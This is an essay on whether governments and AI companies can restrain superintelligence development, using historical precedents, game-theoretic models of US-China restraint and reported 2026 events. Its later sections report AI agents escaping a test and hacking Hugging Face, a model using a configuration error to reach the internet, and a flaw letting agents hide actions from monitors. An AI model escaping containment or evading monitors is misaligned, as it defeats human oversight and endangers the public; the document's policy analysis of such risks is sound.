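Four cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often restraint succeeds. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas lists many more cases in which states delayed or abandoned technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they are known to have considered or begun.

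Maas thinks that lists of technologies states have held back are too short, because people remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget technologies that nobody built. Historians may also misread the cases they find. If a government drops a project because it is too dangerous, people later tend to assume that the project would never have worked.

It is also possible to count too many cases as restraint, since governments drop many projects because they are expensive or because something else does the job better. Long-range missiles, for example, left little need for a nuclear-powered bomber. Maas accepts that motives were mixed and often hard to establish. He also points out that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. None of these is true of AI. He recommends somewhat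 less pessimism about restraint, but doesn't claim that it would be easy or that it is currently the best policy.

AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, has studied fewer cases in more depth. Rick Korzekwa summarises three of them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. The first is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition has stopped even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, where safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier.

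Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Accidents and scandals strengthen such norms for decades. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Builders of power stations, for instance, learn from each one they complete, so they learn less when they build fewer. Korzekwa is unsure whether limiting use would slow AI development, because a company might be able to develop a dangerous system without selling it to anyone.

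Norms among scientists can also be fragile. For decades, climate researchers avoided studying geoengineering. Then the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. A taboo on AI research would be harder to establish, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

Korzekwa is mainly unsure whether anyone in his cases was strongly tempted to go ahead. Faster vaccine trials would have benefited the world, but they might not have earned a vaccine company much more money. AI companies, however, clearly expect to profit from stronger models.

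Researchers also can't use these collections to work out how often governments succeed in holding back a technology, because the cases were chosen for being successes. AI Impacts looks for "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a list of every technology that governments had tried to hold back, including the failures.

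One clear failure was the United States' attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption, which it treated as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, copies soon appeared abroad, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the controls. A RAND report on four precedents for AI, including encryption, concludes that physical and non-physical assets pose different challenges for governments. Unlike chips, published model weights can spread the way PGP did.

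Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. In 1985, a historian could reasonably have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. If a ban had failed and everyone had died as a result, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such failures from history is not reassuring.

### When one violation may be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, that people hold back technologies all the time, citing new drugs, nuclear power and hairdressing, which every American state licenses. These examples show that governments can slow an industry down. But a little unlicensed hairdressing does little harm, and most of the bans above could also succeed despite some cheating.

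Korzekwa sees this as a reason for pessimism. A rule that halves the number of nuclear power stations also cuts their waste by about half. But if a single AI can endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

How much an imperfect ban helps depends on how likely each violation is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 groups would build a dangerous AI without a ban and that the ban stops 95 of them. For CFCs, stopping 95 of 100 equal polluters would remove 95 per cent of the damage. If each AI independently has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe from n of them is

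1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of catastrophe from each AI (q) | No ban (n = 100) | Ban stops 95 of the 100 (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 97% |
| 5% | 99% | 23% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |

The ban achieves almost nothing except delay if q is 50 per cent, but prevents most of the danger if q is 5 per cent or less. People who think that any superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone therefore need a nearly perfect ban, while those who worry about weaker systems can accept a less effective one.

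The NPT gives a rough idea of how long a serious ban might last before its first failure. In the 56 years since it took effect in 1970, four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), an average of one every 14 years. If that rate held steady, the chance of at least one new builder within ten years would be 1 − e^(−10/14), or about 51 per cent. Only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built its bomb. Counting that case alone, the chance falls to about 16 per cent over ten years and 41 per cent over thirty.

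Four events are too few for a precise estimate, and the rate for AI would probably rise as dangerous AI became cheaper to build. Still, an average wait of 14 years would be far longer than most delays that a limit on computing power alone seems likely to achieve.

The NPT also had an easier aim than a ban on superintelligence would, because it let five countries keep their weapons. The closest precedent for a ban on every country is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. Robichaud suggests the plan failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly take the plan as a warning. One concludes that rivals will not see a proposal as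 fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. But the review also notes that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

Robichaud also advises people not to despair if the first rules for AI are weak, because the first nuclear rules were weak too. They became stronger over about three decades, after shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Governments could learn this way because neither shock was a catastrophe. They could do the same with AI only if the early failures involved systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

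## Would the United States, China and the AI companies hold back?

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. For superintelligence, the choice rests mainly with the governments of the United States and China and a handful of companies. Each of them might prefer that nobody build it, but still build it for fear that somebody else will. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he thinks it would happen without him.

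### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two powers choose every three months whether to hold back or build. The table gives one side's payoff for a single period, using invented numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

In a single period, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3. If the game continues, each side can answer cheating with a race. Suppose that both hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both build for good. Let d be the weight each gives to the next period compared with the present one. Holding back for ever is worth

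3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

If the rival needs k periods to discover the cheating, the cheat gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, which is worth

(5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ 0.5

So d has to be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four. In either case, a government has to care at least half as much about the time when its rival finds out as it does about today. Most governments probably care that much about next year, so an agreement could still hold if inspectors needed a year to catch a cheat.

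However, d also has to reflect the chance that the agreement will last. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a new leader will abandon it, d cannot exceed 0.7 a year. Inspectors who need two years to catch a cheat would then be too slow, because d over two years would be at most 0.49 (0.7²). If the threatened punishment is a permanent race, one false alarm would also be enough to start it. Racing for a few periods and then returning to restraint would make false alarms less harmful, but would deter cheating less.

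### If the first cheat wins for good

This calculation assumes that the rival can always punish a cheat later. A government that secretly finished a superintelligence, and could control it, might be beyond punishment. Suppose there is a chance w that the cheat finishes before the rival notices and then gets 5 in every period for ever. Restraint now holds only if

(1 − w)d^k ≥ 0.5

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d if w = 0 | If w = 20% | If w = 40% | If w = 60% |
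|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | Restraint fails |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Restraint fails |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Restraint fails |

Once w is above 50 per cent, restraint fails even if both governments care about the distant future as much as the present. Patience can even make restraint less likely, because a patient government values a permanent win more. Slow detection also does more harm than the table shows, since w rises the longer a cheat works undetected. An agreement therefore needs inspectors who can find a secret project well before it finishes.

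The result changes again if the winner expects to lose control of what it builds. Suppose a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, including its makers, and count that outcome as 0 in every later period. Winning for good is then worth 5(1 − x) on average, which is less than the 3 from restraint when x is above 40 per cent. If a government counts extinction as −5 instead, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. When the risk is above the threshold, neither side would want to cheat even if it were certain to win.

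Many people who take the danger seriously give it a lower probability than that. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and extinction counts as 0, a certain win is still worth 4.5. Leaders could therefore fully accept the experts' warnings and still be tempted to cheat.

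### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company might do this because stopping while others continue gives the worst payoff in the game's table.

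In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or even pause development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it gave few details but cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they were complying. In July, AI company employees asked in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" for the means to slow automated research.

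OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause followed an incident in July, when a swarm of the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause. Early tests suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical.

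In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

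No law required OpenAI to do any of this, which counts against the view that a company in a race will never stop. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

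Amodei went further than other company heads in asking for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

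Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. He says that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

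Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but not against a dangerous AI that a company built for its own use.

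In November, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. The last two concern only whether a pause is desirable. The first is a good objection to a pause by democracies alone, but not to one that China joined and inspectors could check.

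### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and the heads of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside reviews. Trump described it as a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, and no company can rely on it to make rivals hold back.

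His position had changed little by 19 November, when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said AI had "some bad elements" that governments must manage carefully, but that the United States would oppose "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Many Americans disagree with Trump about how fast AI should develop. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China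 was that important, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Another poll found that a third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). More see a high risk of hacking (73 per cent) and lost jobs (65 per cent).

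Neither poll shows majority support for a ban. People who think AI is moving too fast may want safety tests or protection for workers, and might reject a halt that raised prices or helped China. Labow also reports that 39 per cent trust neither party to handle AI well, while those who prefer one party are split almost evenly between the two. A politician who promised restraint would therefore have a receptive public, but neither party has an established advantage on the issue.

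In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories were self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of what most voters want. But the statement gives governments conditions for ending a ban, which many calls for a pause lack.

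### The talks with China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The American announcement called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese one called them the AI Dialogue. They also differed on whether the next exchange would be "by November", as the American one said, or "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article.

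Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Before the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue that month.

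Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

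An incident channel could help prevent the false alarms that would end restraint in the game. A rule about military decisions is also useful, but it only limits how armies use AI, so a country could follow it while training a superintelligence. Neither leader has publicly offered to limit training.

The talks may matter more as a habit, because governments that expect to keep bargaining have more to lose by cheating. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They have also agreed on a trade truce until January 2027 and a framework for cutting tariffs. But the truce could also make leaders reluctant to accuse each other of cheating.

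### China's reasons to decline

China is behind the United States in AI, and a freeze could keep it there. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and would combine it with restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper whose articles are not official policy, called his proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance.

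Such terms would lower China's payoff from joint restraint. If China got 2 instead of 3, it would keep the agreement only if d^k were at least 0.75. With discovery after four periods, d would have to be at least 0.93 instead of 0.84. If China got 1, the same as in a race, it would have no reason to hold back. An agreement that left the export controls in place might therefore need to compensate China another way, for instance by letting it buy chips for monitored inference.

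Chinese researchers also doubt the motives of American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion days before its June call for a pause. A company with one of the strongest models would gain if its competitors stopped trying to overtake it. This incentive is a reason to make Anthropic's restraint as easy to check as everyone else's, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

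Restraint would also conflict with China's foreign policy. In July, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. A ban on publishing strong models would take away one of the main things China offers these countries. An agreement could still allow China to share existing models and models built for specific uses, such as medicine.

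The American government has also offered China little. If China offered to stop while Trump was promising never to "stifle" AI, it would risk the zero in the table. China's leaders can therefore wait for the United States to hold back first, and the American government cites China as its reason for not doing so.

### Why both might still gain

China's best reason to hold back is that it might lose the race. It has far less AI compute than the United States, and if progress speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, being some months behind could be decisive. A joint halt would deny the United States that advantage, and MIRI's draft treaty would give China an equal say in every decision.

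In a joint halt, the United States would give up its lead, but that lead is valuable only if Americans can control what they build. The halt would keep China from catching up through theft or smuggled chips. American companies could go on selling their existing models, though they would lose the revenue they expect from stronger ones. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would let developers spend time on safety without losing commercial advantage or the country's lead. That is plausible for a slowdown of a year or two, but much less so for a halt of several decades.

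American and Chinese leaders might support a halt even if they find it far-fetched that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also protect people from mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, and would reduce the risk that AI destabilises relations between states. But these dangers are less severe than extinction, so they also justify less drastic measures. A government worried mainly about unemployment would probably choose taxes or retraining over a worldwide ban.

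Scher and his co-authors expect leaders to be willing to agree to a halt once they understand the danger. The events of 2026 support this only weakly. After the attack on Hugging Face, company heads who had been racing one another began asking for limits, and the two governments agreed on a way to report incidents. Yet Trump later called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. A more harmful incident might change his mind, but it could also persuade him to speed up military AI.

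### What partial restraint would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer.

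The six-month estimate could be too low, since Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy. The estimate of a couple of years is harder to judge. Mistral already has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so hardware alone would not hold it back for two years. But the United States and China could make it hard for outsiders to buy more chips, and few governments would want to defy both. Scher and his co-authors expect that a coalition led by the two countries, if worried enough, could bring in almost everyone else or suppress their projects.

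Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent the time making models safe. He considers this more realistic now than in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. Scher and his co-authors expect the problem to be much harder and would prepare for a delay of decades.

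A partial halt that didn't cover research would also leave a harder problem when it ended. If methods kept becoming ten times more efficient each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 after a two-year halt.
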